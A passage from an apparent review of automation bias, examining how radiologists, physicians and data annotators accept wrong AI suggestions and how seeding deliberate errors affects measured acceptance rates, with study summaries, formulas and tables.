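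The researchers also scored how strongly the wrong suggestions biased each reader's ratings. When the suggested category was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, the average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The abstract reports a difference between the groups only for suggestions that were too high. Suggestions that are too low could cause a cancer to be missed, so the experiment gives less reason to think that experience protects against the most dangerous mistakes. But the most experienced group had only five readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

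### What the missing unaided reading leaves open

Nobody in this experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, so we cannot calculate excess acceptance. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read than the others, although difficulty is unlikely to explain all of a 60-point drop.

Scores with right suggestions are also a poor substitute for unaided scores. Readers with five months of experience did almost as well as readers with 11 years, probably because the suggestions gave them many of the answers. Part of the 60-point drop may therefore reflect the loss of this help rather than harm from the wrong suggestions.

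The lack of an unaided reading matters most for the question of expertise. Suppose that, without suggestions, the inexperienced readers would have rated 50% of the 12 mammograms correctly and the very experienced readers 76%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's score by about 30 points, which would mean that the very experienced readers knew more but were just as easy to mislead. If both groups would have scored 80%, the loss would have been 60 points for the inexperienced readers and about 35 for the very experienced ones, and experience would have given real protection. The published results are compatible with both possibilities.

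According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill at assigning categories a two. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this low confidence may have made them more likely to follow wrong advice. But deferring may be a sensible choice for a beginner when the system has just been right ten times in a row.

Inexperienced readers accepted at most 80.2% of the AI's wrong suggestions, because some of their wrong answers may have been categories the AI had not suggested.

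### Experienced readers and a real program's mistakes

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), from a University of Nottingham team led by Yan Chen, did include an unaided reading. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial program made by Lunit. The program marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100, and readers saw every mark that scored at least 10. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

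The errors were natural, but the researchers had selected cases to include many of them. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put marks on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

| Cases | Measure (median reader) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed (14) | Cancers recalled | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases the AI marked (14) | Healthy women not recalled | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers that the AI missed when reading without AI, but only five or six when reading with it. The miss rate for these cancers was 29% without AI and 61% with it, or 32 percentage points higher. In the older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, the miss rate for cancers the computer left unmarked was 21 points higher with computer aid. A median of 14 years' experience did not prevent a large drop in detection.

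The second row is surprising, because the AI's false marks seem to have made readers more accurate. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's article about the paper, includes an example that may help explain this. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when they read it unaided, but only two did so when they saw the AI's three marks, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A reader who was already worried about the image may have found such low scores reassuring. If so, the study counted these marks as false alarms even though the reader took them as evidence that the woman was healthy. The result would then be weak evidence of how well experts resist a false mark with a score of 90.

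#### Could the second round explain the change?

Every reader did the unaided round first, so anything else that changed between the rounds could have affected the comparison. If readers had simply become more reluctant to recall women in the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is what happened. It would help to check whether they also recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI did mark, because general reluctance would lower that number but trust in the marks would not.

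The AI itself may also make readers more reluctant to recall women. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with a test set rich in cancers, AI support lowered the share of cancers that readers caught by 7% and raised the share of healthy women they cleared by 28%. The Nottingham result may therefore reflect both a general shift towards fewer recalls and a specific effect of missing marks.

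#### What the eye-tracking adds

The Nottingham team recorded where readers looked and found small changes. On cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated (held their gaze on one spot) 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. On healthy cases with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant.

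The researchers interpret the first change as reduced search effort, which led readers to overlook cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes them as saying that "true AI suggestions did not alter fixation behavior". This counts against the explanation that readers were just more familiar with the images in the second round, since familiarity should have affected every kind of case. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why the share of cancers recalled fell from 71% to 39%. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. The fixation rate over the whole image doesn't show whether readers never looked at a cancer or saw it and dismissed it.

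### Missing marks and false marks

The Nottingham researchers concluded that software makers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. A missing mark is likely to be more misleading than a false one. An expert can look at the place a false mark points to and disagree, but a missing mark, as Baltay and colleagues note, gives no cue for a second look, so the reader has to find the problem without help.

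Because cancer is rare, it is also reasonable for a reader to rely on the absence of a mark. Suppose that eight of 1,000 women screened have cancer, and that an AI marks seven of them along with 100 healthy women. Only seven of the 107 marked women have cancer, so a reader soon learns that most marks are false. Of the 893 unmarked women, one has cancer. A reader who relaxes when there is no mark will almost always be right, and will get very little feedback about the exception.

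Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied nine radiologists who searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Many assumed that the makers of the commercial software had tuned it to miss as little as possible, and they showed little concern about what it might overlook. They thought it was their job to reject the false marks.

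Other experiments show that false alarms can be at least as harmful as missing alerts. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, missing alerts raised the students' error rate by about 29 points and false alerts by about 57. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers in particular followed categories that were too high. Their experiment cannot test the effect of a missing mark, because every mammogram came with a category. Even a category that was too low was an explicit suggestion, which a reader could compare with the image and reject.

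The kind of display may explain much of the disagreement. A mark on a mammogram only suggests where to look, and the reader decides what is there. A BI-RADS category or a drug alert supplies a conclusion, which is harder to dismiss for someone who doesn't know enough to reach their own. The Nottingham readers were also far more experienced than Lyell's students or Dratsch's novices. The evidence that people handle false alarms well therefore comes mainly from experts looking at marks.

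### Comparisons on the same cases

The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that expertise can protect against false marks, because it included the unaided reading that Dratsch's experiment lacked. The readers were three trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three specialist neuroradiologists. Each judged 20 scans both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had AI for only one of two sets of scans, which removes the fixed-order problem of the Nottingham study. Ten of the scans contained a false mark, which was again a natural error that the researchers had selected.

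Without AI, the trainees rated the falsely marked places "certainly not" an aneurysm in 63% of readings, the qualified radiologists in 60% and the specialists in 63%. With the false marks visible, the figure fell to 23% for the trainees and 47% for the qualified radiologists but stayed at 63% for the specialists. Because the groups started at almost the same level, prior knowledge is a less likely explanation for their different responses to the marks than it is in Dratsch's experiment.

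Moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" counted as a change, so a change did not always mean that a trainee had accepted the false finding outright. But the trainees recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with nine without AI. This was not necessarily a failure of judgement, because two of the radiologists said they would feel legally obliged to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. The trainees also gained the most from the AI's correct marks, finding every aneurysm with its help and only 69% without it. The specialists changed little in response to either correct or false marks. With three readers in each group, however, one unusually stubborn or trusting person could have changed the result.

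#### Planted errors in breast imaging

Recent experiments with planted errors have given conflicting results on how much experience helps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's categories by one step without telling the radiologists. The radiologists followed the altered category in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and abandoned a correct first opinion for it in 34% when they saw it afterwards.

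When the advice came first, the two least experienced readers followed 25 of 60 altered categories (42%), and the two most experienced followed 18 of 60 (30%). Even if every decision were independent, the approximate 95% interval for the difference would run from −5 to 29 points, so the study is compatible with anything from no protection to a great deal. These rates also don't subtract how often readers would have chosen the same category without the advice.

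*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. The researchers used ChatGPT to write 15 fictitious breast cases, which two radiologists checked and edited. Each case described the scan findings in words and gave an "AI estimated malignancy risk", with a sentence interpreting it. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was far off. Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one version of every case, chose a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

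| Correct recommendations | Early trainees, right estimate | Early trainees, wrong estimate | Advanced trainees, right estimate | Advanced trainees, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 77% | 45% | 91% | 89% |
| Cancers (wrong estimate too low) | 92% | 48% | 88% | 96% |
| Benign cases (wrong estimate too high) | 76% | 48% | 96% | 92% |

Because the same cases appeared with right and wrong estimates, differences in difficulty cannot explain these results. There was no unaided condition here either, so the 32-point drop among early trainees combines the benefit of right estimates with the harm of wrong ones. The missing control matters less for the advanced trainees, whose two scores were only about one point apart. A large benefit or harm would have produced a larger difference, though the 95% interval still includes a drop of up to 11 points.

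Trainees resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's experts, who had read mammograms for over a decade, but the trainees didn't have to interpret an image. They read a description of what the scan showed, and the wrong risk estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the suitable ones. Advanced trainees noticed the conflict, giving the wrong estimates a median confidence of one out of five and the right ones a five. Early trainees gave the wrong estimates a three. Expertise seems to have helped here by letting people recognise the error, and it may help much less when an image is ambiguous enough for a wrong category to look defensible.

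The experiment also shows that a wrong suggestion can influence trainees even when they choose the correct label. When trainees chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the estimate in 19% of their recommendations about what to do. A test that checked only the category would have missed these errors.

#### Advice from language models

The trial summarised by NEJM Clinician tested a different kind of expertise. All 44 participants were physicians recruited in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the investigators inserted errors into ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the six fictitious patients for half of the physicians, and gave the other half the original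 recommendations.

Physicians who received error-free advice named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice included errors. The adjusted difference was 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 27. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if those errors caused the whole loss, it was about twice as large in the affected cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which would have diluted the effect further. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians, but everyone had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Because the comparison group received good advice instead of none, the difference again combines the loss of good advice with the harm from wrong advice.

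Experienced specialists also sometimes follow a language model's natural errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases. When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists in that group gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists gave the first one in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 was not wrong on the same set of cases in both formats, so differences between the cases may explain some of this gap.

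#### Skill, seniority and confidence

Researchers usually measure expertise in years of experience, which only roughly predicts performance. In the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, CAD hindered the most skilled readers on difficult cancers. CAD can cause a miss only when the reader would have found the cancer unaided, and skilled readers find more cancers unaided. A strong reader can therefore make fewer errors than a weak one overall but more errors because of CAD.

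Confidence may matter separately from knowledge. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants with more professional experience or more belief in their own ability relied less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while working with the AI relied on it more, and confidence does not protect annotators if it comes from the AI.

Long experience with images is different from experience with a particular program. The Nottingham readers had used AI very little, so they had few chances to learn where it fails. Regular use might teach them this, but it might also make them complacent. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experts used to a reliable system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

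### From test sets to screening

All of these experiments contain far more cancers and AI errors than ordinary screening. In the Nottingham study, two thirds of the cases were cancers and the AI was wrong on 28 of 60. In Pesapane's, half of the cases were malignant. In a screening programme, usually fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Researchers raise these proportions because a reader might otherwise have to judge thousands of ordinary mammograms to see a handful of cancers that the AI had missed.

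This changes how people read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI on a cancer-rich set had markedly more detections and false alarms than the original screening readers. The Nottingham readers found 71% of the AI-missed cancers unaided, but they may find a smaller share in practice. If so, they would have fewer detections to lose when the AI fails to mark a cancer, and the drop could be smaller than 32 points.

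Pesapane's team describes its experiment as a controlled demonstration of the direction of the bias and how far it can be changed, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening. According to AuntMinnie, the Nottingham team advises interpreting its results with care and using them to design further studies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that Dratsch's figures do not carry over directly to practice. Comparisons within a test are still reasonable, since the artificial mix of cases affects both sides, but the individual percentages are not reliable estimates for practice.

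A large loss on the AI's errors is also compatible with an overall benefit, because most of the AI's output is right. If m is the share of cancers that the AI misses, then:

change in cancers found = (1 − m) × gain on marked cancers − m × loss on missed cancers

Suppose AI lowers readers' detection of the cancers it misses by 32 percentage points, as in the Nottingham study. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, readers break even when its correct marks raise their detection of the other 90% by 3.6 points. If it misses 35%, as it did in the Nottingham test set, they need a gain of about 17 points on the rest. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers judged 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and on average were better at distinguishing those with cancer from those without when they had AI.

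## How often the suggestions are wrong

Mammography test sets contain far more AI errors than ordinary screening does. Seeding errors into everyday annotation also raises the share of wrong suggestions, though by less. Annotators who keep finding errors may start to check more carefully, so the acceptance rate during the test may not reflect how they normally work.

The share of items that an organiser seeds is smaller than the suggestion error rate, because the machine also makes natural errors. If the organiser picks items at random:

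e = s + (1 − s) × t

Suppose a tool is wrong on 5% of items and the organiser seeds deliberate errors into 10% of them. Out of 1,000 items, 100 carry a seeded error, and the tool makes about 45 errors of its own on the other 900. Annotators therefore see about 145 wrong suggestions, or 14.5%, nearly three times the tool's usual rate.

Annotators have a good chance of noticing that seeding makes the suggestions wrong more often. With the tool alone, which is wrong 5% of the time, the first 20 suggestions are all correct for 36% of annotators (0.95²⁰). Seeding raises the error rate to 14.5%, and the share falls to 4% (0.855²⁰). But annotators rarely learn which suggestions were wrong, so their impression of the tool depends on the errors they catch. Someone who catches half the errors in the seeded batch will think the tool is wrong about 7% of the time, or more if they also reject some correct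 suggestions.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

Even a perfectly conscientious annotator should accept more wrong suggestions when errors are rare. To end up with as few wrong labels as possible, an annotator should reject a suggestion only if it is more likely to be wrong than right, and that takes stronger evidence when nearly all suggestions are right. For a given d′ (skill at telling wrong suggestions from right ones), the value of c (reluctance to reject) that produces the fewest wrong labels is:

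best c = ln[(1 − e) ÷ e] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an annotator with a d′ of 2, seeding 10% of the items has this effect:

| | Tool alone (5% wrong) | With seeds (14.5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Best c | 1.47 | 0.89 |
| Acceptance rate | 68% | 46% |
| Overcorrection rate | 0.7% | 3.0% |

The annotator is equally skilled and careful in both columns, yet the seeds lower the acceptance rate by more than 20 points. The formula assumes that annotators know the error rate and consider missing an error as bad as changing a correct label to a wrong one. Real annotators will only roughly follow it, but it shows that a seeding rate of 10% is not a small intervention.

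Experiments on visual search have found a similar pattern. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes one by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants looked for a target in a series of displays. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs in clinical work. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinical reading routine, trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

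Kunar reports two explanations, which may both be true. When targets are rare, people may become more reluctant to say that one is present, which corresponds to a higher c. They may also give up searching sooner, and eye-tracking supports this, because people make fewer eye movements when targets are rare. Giving up early should also lower d′, because people have less information to judge from. A test with many seeds could therefore make annotators look more skilled than they are in ordinary work, as well as less trusting.

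The rare targets in these experiments are reasonably comparable to the machine's rare errors in a seeding test, because an annotator checking labels that a machine has filled in is looking for wrong ones. The percentages may not carry over, though. In computer-aided detection, targets and machine errors can both be rare. Kunar describes experiments in which participants searched for a letter T among Ls with the help of computer marks, and an incorrect mark did more harm when Ts were rare.

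#### Complacency

Research on automation offers more direct evidence. Psychologists call it complacency when people supervising an automated system check it too little and miss failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring this tendency, cites an experiment that varied how reliable the system was. People detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task manually.

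How well annotators catch errors may depend on how steady the tool's reliability is, as well as how high it is. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. Because the study compared steady with changing reliability, it provides little evidence about the effect of the error rate itself, though it is sometimes cited as proof that people miss rare errors. It does suggest that organisers should not bunch their seeds together, because a batch full of errors after several clean ones would make the tool's reliability vary and might make annotators more alert than usual.

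The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do except monitor the system. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a related pattern in medicine, where people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. An annotator who only confirms or corrects labels may therefore be less prone to complacency than a doctor who glances at an alert while treating a patient. Fatigue and time pressure could still make annotators careless, so a short, quiet test session probably won't predict well how they work in the last hour of the day.

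### Language experiments with different error rates

Rehbein and colleagues compared two error rates in the same annotation task. They divided 360 sentences into three batches. Each of the six annotators labelled one batch without suggestions, one with reference labels to which the team had added errors, and one with the output of a real program called Shalmaneser. The pairs of annotators worked through the three conditions in different orders.

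| Suggestions | Share of suggested labels that were wrong | Average score of the untouched labels | Annotators' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.4 |
| Reference labels with inserted errors | 9% | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Shalmaneser | 28% | 66.7 | 89.1 |

The program's errors were three times as common as the inserted ones, and it left about 13% of the verbs without a label. Annotators who started from its output still did no worse than they did unaided. The difference between 89.1 and 87.4 was not statistically significant, though the improvement with the mostly right labels was significant.

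The published counts also limit how high the acceptance rates could have been. The six annotators saw 168 wrong labels from Shalmaneser in total and submitted 60 wrong labels. Even if all 60 were suggestions they had left unchanged, they accepted at most 36% of the program's errors. With the inserted errors, they saw 60 wrong labels and submitted 40, so the maximum is 67%. These figures are consistent with people accepting rare errors more often, but they don't establish it, because the true rate for the inserted errors could be anywhere up to 67%.

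Many of the remaining mistakes were probably the annotators' own. They submitted 53 wrong labels when they had no suggestions, nearly as many as with Shalmaneser's. Rehbein and colleagues also found that annotators had trouble with the same categories in all three conditions, and that these differed from the categories that were difficult for the program. Another difficulty is that the errors in the two sets of suggestions differed in kind as well as number, since people made one set and a program made the other.

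#### The point where suggestions stop helping

In *First Results in a Study Evaluating Pre-annotation and Correction Propagation*, Felt, Ringger and colleagues (2012) asked how accurate suggestions must be to be worth showing. Their annotators analysed the structure of words in classical Syriac, a language with few digital resources. In a preliminary analysis, suggestions improved annotators' accuracy when at least 60% of the suggestions were right, and their speed when at least 80% were. The team's later, fuller analysis found significant gains in both once 70% were right, with speed improving by 25–35% and accuracy by 5–7%.

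Like the break-even points for AI in screening, these thresholds depend on both the gains from right suggestions and the losses from wrong ones. If suggestions broke even at 60% accuracy, a wrong suggestion would do 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good (0.6 ÷ 0.4). For speed, breaking even at 80% would mean that a wrong suggestion wastes four times as much time as a right one saves, which is plausible because the annotator has to read the wrong suggestion, reject it and then do the original work. But the real break-even points could be lower, since 60% and 80% are only the lowest levels at which Felt and colleagues detected an improvement.

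The threshold also depends on the task. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites automation research in which an aid may be worse than none if its accuracy falls below 70–75%. About 72% of Shalmaneser's labels were right, within that range, and its effect on the annotators was indeed too small to distinguish from zero. Annotators working in Syriac may have benefited from worse suggestions because they found the work harder without help.

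Organisers who seed wrong suggestions risk making a tool too inaccurate to save annotators time. If a tool is right on 85% of items, seeding wrong suggestions on a random 10% of them lowers its accuracy to 76.5%. That is below the level at which suggestions clearly saved time in the preliminary Syriac analysis.

#### Adapting to a mixture of tools

Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025), in *Pre-annotation Matters*, tested whether annotators adjust their effort to the quality of the suggestions they see. Two native speakers annotated 558 sentences in Alsatian, a group of dialects related to German. For every word, they corrected a suggested part-of-speech tag and a suggested grammatical link to another word. For each sentence, the researchers gave the two annotators the output of different, randomly chosen tools. The tools included two models of the parser UDPipe trained on standard German, the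 language model Mistral Large, and a parser from the platform ArboratorGrew trained on German and related dialects. After each batch, the annotators compared their work and agreed on a final version.

The published figures make it possible to estimate how many errors survived the annotators' first pass. Before their discussion, the annotators agreed with Mistral's tags on about 92% of words. Judged by the final version, only 89% of Mistral's tags were right. On at least 3% of words, then, an annotator must have kept a tag that the pair later considered wrong. That is about 31% of the tags Mistral got wrong. The same calculation for every tool gives these minimum acceptance rates:

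| Tool | Tags wrong | Wrong tags kept (at least) | Links wrong | Wrong links kept (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 11% | 31% | 55% | 8% |
| ArboratorGrew | 13% | 23% | 41% | 9% |
| UDPipe, first model (GSD) | 18% | 17% | 40% | 8% |
| UDPipe, second model (HDT) | 23% | 16% | 49% | 6% |

The estimates are rough because rounding in the published figures can shift the minimum for tags by several points. They may also be too low, because an error that both annotators kept could have stayed in the final version and counted as correct.

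For tags, the minimum is highest for Mistral, the tool with the fewest errors. This is more likely because the better tools made subtler mistakes than because the annotators trusted Mistral more. The tool changed at random from sentence to sentence, so they had little chance to form an opinion of each one. They may also have judged each sentence by its first few suggestions and relaxed if these looked good.

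The difference between tags and links is larger, and the annotators had four months to learn what to expect. About half of the links were wrong, and the annotators may have kept fewer than one wrong link in ten. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that the annotators relied too much on the tags because they seemed good enough, and corrected the links more actively because they seemed full of errors. This is consistent with people checking more carefully when errors are common. But a wrong link may be easier to spot than a wrong tag, and the experiment had no condition without suggestions for comparison.

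None of these experiments changed the error rate while keeping the errors themselves the same. To do that, an organiser would show every annotator the same set of wrong suggestions and vary how many of the other suggestions were wrong. Any difference in how often annotators accepted the suggestions in that set would be due to the error rate.

### Whether acceptance grows with experience

If annotators adjust to a tool's quality, a long run of good suggestions should gradually make them less careful. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this with 21 social science students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. The students labelled each tweet as supporting, opposing, merely commenting on or unrelated to government measures against the pandemic. One group of seven worked without suggestions. A second received suggestions from a model trained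 on 200 expert-labelled tweets. A third started with the same model, but in the second round received suggestions from a version also trained on their own labels.

Each student labelled two rounds of 100 tweets. The second group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and the third group accepted 68% and then 69%. The researchers concluded that the students remained critical. They also pointed out that students had corrected many suggestions, including those for 99 unrelated tweets that the model had labelled as comments on the measures.

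These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they cover all suggestions, right and wrong. Suppose 30% of the suggestions were wrong. If students accepted 94% of the right ones and 24% of the wrong ones, they would have accepted 73% overall. If they later accepted 88% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones, they would have accepted 72% overall. The overall rate would have hardly changed, even though the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions rose by almost half.

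The experiment included 30 tweets with known answers in each round, but they could not settle the matter. The model had been trained on these tweets, so 97% of its suggestions for the second group were right, leaving about two wrong suggestions per student across both rounds. On expert-labelled tweets that the researchers had held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. Mixing in the test tweets would therefore have lowered the suggestion error rate from about 32% to about 23%. Control items can also lower the error rate in a test if their suggestions are more accurate than usual.

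Beck, Lee and colleagues also removed one student, who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything. This was sensible for a dataset that other researchers would use, but such people are part of what a study of acceptance measures, and without them the published rates cover only the annotators who were making an effort. Organisers should decide before the test how to treat such annotators, and report the acceptance rate with and without them.

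The organiser also loses control of the suggestion error rate when the model updates as people work. In the third group, the model learned separately from each student's labels, and by the second round its suggestions differed between students. The average acceptance rate stayed about the same, but the gap between students widened. A model that learns from an annotator's mistakes will start to suggest them, and the annotator will agree. The acceptance rate then rises even though the person checks no less carefully.

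#### First impressions

Two rounds of 100 tweets may be too short to show a gradual change, but early experience can still affect trust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants worked with automation whose reliability changed between blocks of trials. Its initial reliability affected how much they trusted it, but their trust did not follow the later changes, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance. Annotators seldom get feedback, so they have even less reason to revise a first impression.

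Several experiments have deliberately shaped participants' first impression of the machine's accuracy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues began with ten right suggestions. Placing Dratsch's 12 wrong suggestions at random among the 50 mammograms would have produced such a start only 5% of the time. Their result therefore applies to readers who had reason to think the AI was more accurate than it was.

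The order of conditions in the experiment by Rehbein and colleagues also gives a small test of whether good suggestions make annotators careless. Four annotators went straight from the mostly right labels to Shalmaneser's output. Two of them worked without suggestions afterwards, and both scored lower with Shalmaneser's output than without suggestions. The other two had worked without suggestions first, when they had the least practice, and they scored higher with Shalmaneser's output. Practice explains both results, as the researchers suspected for the first pair.

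### Few seeds or many

If an organiser plants only a few errors, the measured acceptance rate will be imprecise, but planting many will change the behaviour they want to measure. The table shows this for one annotator who labels 1,000 items with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, assuming that the annotator accepts 40% of the planted errors and that each decision is independent of the others.

| Seeded errors | Suggestion error rate | 95% interval for the acceptance rate |
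|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 17% to 69% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 14.5% | 31% to 50% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 33% to 47% |

Ten seeds barely change the annotator's experience, but they leave the interval too wide to be much use. With 200, the interval is fairly narrow, but the annotator is working with a tool that is wrong almost five times as often as the real one. The problem is also worse than the table shows, because the acceptance rate probably falls as seeds become more frequent.

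The easiest way to collect more decisions while keeping the error rate low is usually to spread the seeds over more people. If ten annotators each label 1,000 items with their own set of ten seeds, the organiser gets 100 decisions and each person still sees an error rate of only 6%. This works well for questions about the whole group, such as whether pre-annotation is safe for a project, but ten decisions per person are too few to identify which annotators are careless.

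To judge individual annotators, the organiser can keep the seeds sparse and collect results over a longer period. An annotator who labels 500 items a day, 1% of them seeded, will see five seeds a day and 100 in 20 working days. In that time, the annotator may become more skilled, more trusting or more tired, and the developers may update the tool, so the acceptance rate is an average over these changing conditions. Calculating the rate weekly could show a trend, but with about 25 seeds a week, only a large change would be distinguishable from chance.

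The organiser can also replace natural errors with seeded ones, correcting one of the tool's errors for each error planted, which keeps the suggestion error rate at 5%. Someone has to find the natural errors first, and at a rate of 5% this means checking about 200 items to make room for ten seeds. There can also never be more seeds than there were natural errors. After that much checking, the organiser could instead leave the tool's output alone and count how many of the tool's errors annotators accept. Replacement is worth the effort mainly when the organiser wants to test a particular kind of error or place errors on items whose answers nobody disputes.

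A tool's natural errors tend to fall on hard items. If an organiser replaces them with the same number of obvious mistakes on easy items, the tool looks worse than it is, and annotators may become suspicious even though the error rate has not changed. The organiser can reduce this risk by replacing the tool's wrong label on an item with a different wrong label that is about as believable.

If none of this is practical, the organiser can measure the effect of the seeding rate and correct for it. For example, they could randomly assign half of the annotators to a version with 5% of items seeded and half to a version with 15%. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the two groups would see suggestion error rates of 9.8% and 19.3%. If everyone behaved like the ideal annotator with a d′ of 2, the groups would accept 54% and 39% of the errors. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require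 about 160 independent decisions in each group. A straight line through the two results would predict an acceptance rate of 62% at the tool's usual error rate of 5%. The ideal annotator would accept 68%, because acceptance rises more steeply as errors become rare. The estimate would be too low, but much closer than the 54% or 39% from either version alone.

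## Which errors get through: plausibility and difficulty

Two tests with the same share of wrong suggestions can have very different acceptance rates if one uses obvious errors and the other subtle ones. The organiser therefore has to decide what kind of mistake to imitate as well as how many to plant.

A wrong suggestion is plausible if it fits what the annotator can see and knows. In "Jordan exports phosphate to India", the label "person" for "Jordan" is plausible because Jordan is a common first name, while most annotators would notice that "date" is wrong. The same suggestion can look plausible to a trainee and absurd to a specialist. Difficulty is a property of the item, and organisers can measure it by counting how many annotators get the item wrong without a suggestion. The table shows plausibility and difficulty separately for the task of copying a company's greenhouse gas emissions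 from its annual report.

| | Easy item (one clearly labelled figure) | Hard item (the right figure depends on reporting rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong suggestion | 48,371 instead of 48,317 | A figure from the same table that the rules exclude |
| Implausible wrong suggestion | "12%" | "12%" |

Unaided error rates are less informative about plausibility. If some unaided annotators label Jordan a person, that label is clearly believable. But although hardly anyone would miscopy 48,317 as 48,371 unaided, some would still accept the wrong number if a machine suggested it. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a similar gap in hiring decisions. Participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but when a simulated AI made severely biased recommendations, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the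 time.

Organisers need to measure plausibility separately from the acceptance rate, because otherwise "annotators accept plausible errors more often" would be true by definition. One option is to show other annotators the right and wrong labels side by side, without saying which is which, and count how many choose the wrong one.

Fluent writing can also make an error plausible. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluency and citations strongly shaped how people evaluated language models' answers, and could hide factual errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. Some of those errors were harmful omissions, which leave no odd text for a reviewer to notice.

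### Ten tables of emissions figures

Beck and colleagues' experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers compared several kinds of error within one task. The tables came from a dataset built for *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4 to extract emissions figures from 139 company reports. People then checked the figures and chose a reason from a list for each one they considered wrong. The experimenters based the errors in their made-up "AI" values on common mistakes in this dataset.

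Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the annotator marked the value as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products. A summary of the rules stayed at the bottom of the screen. For example, a value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount instead of a percentage.

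| Kind of error | Caught | Accepted |
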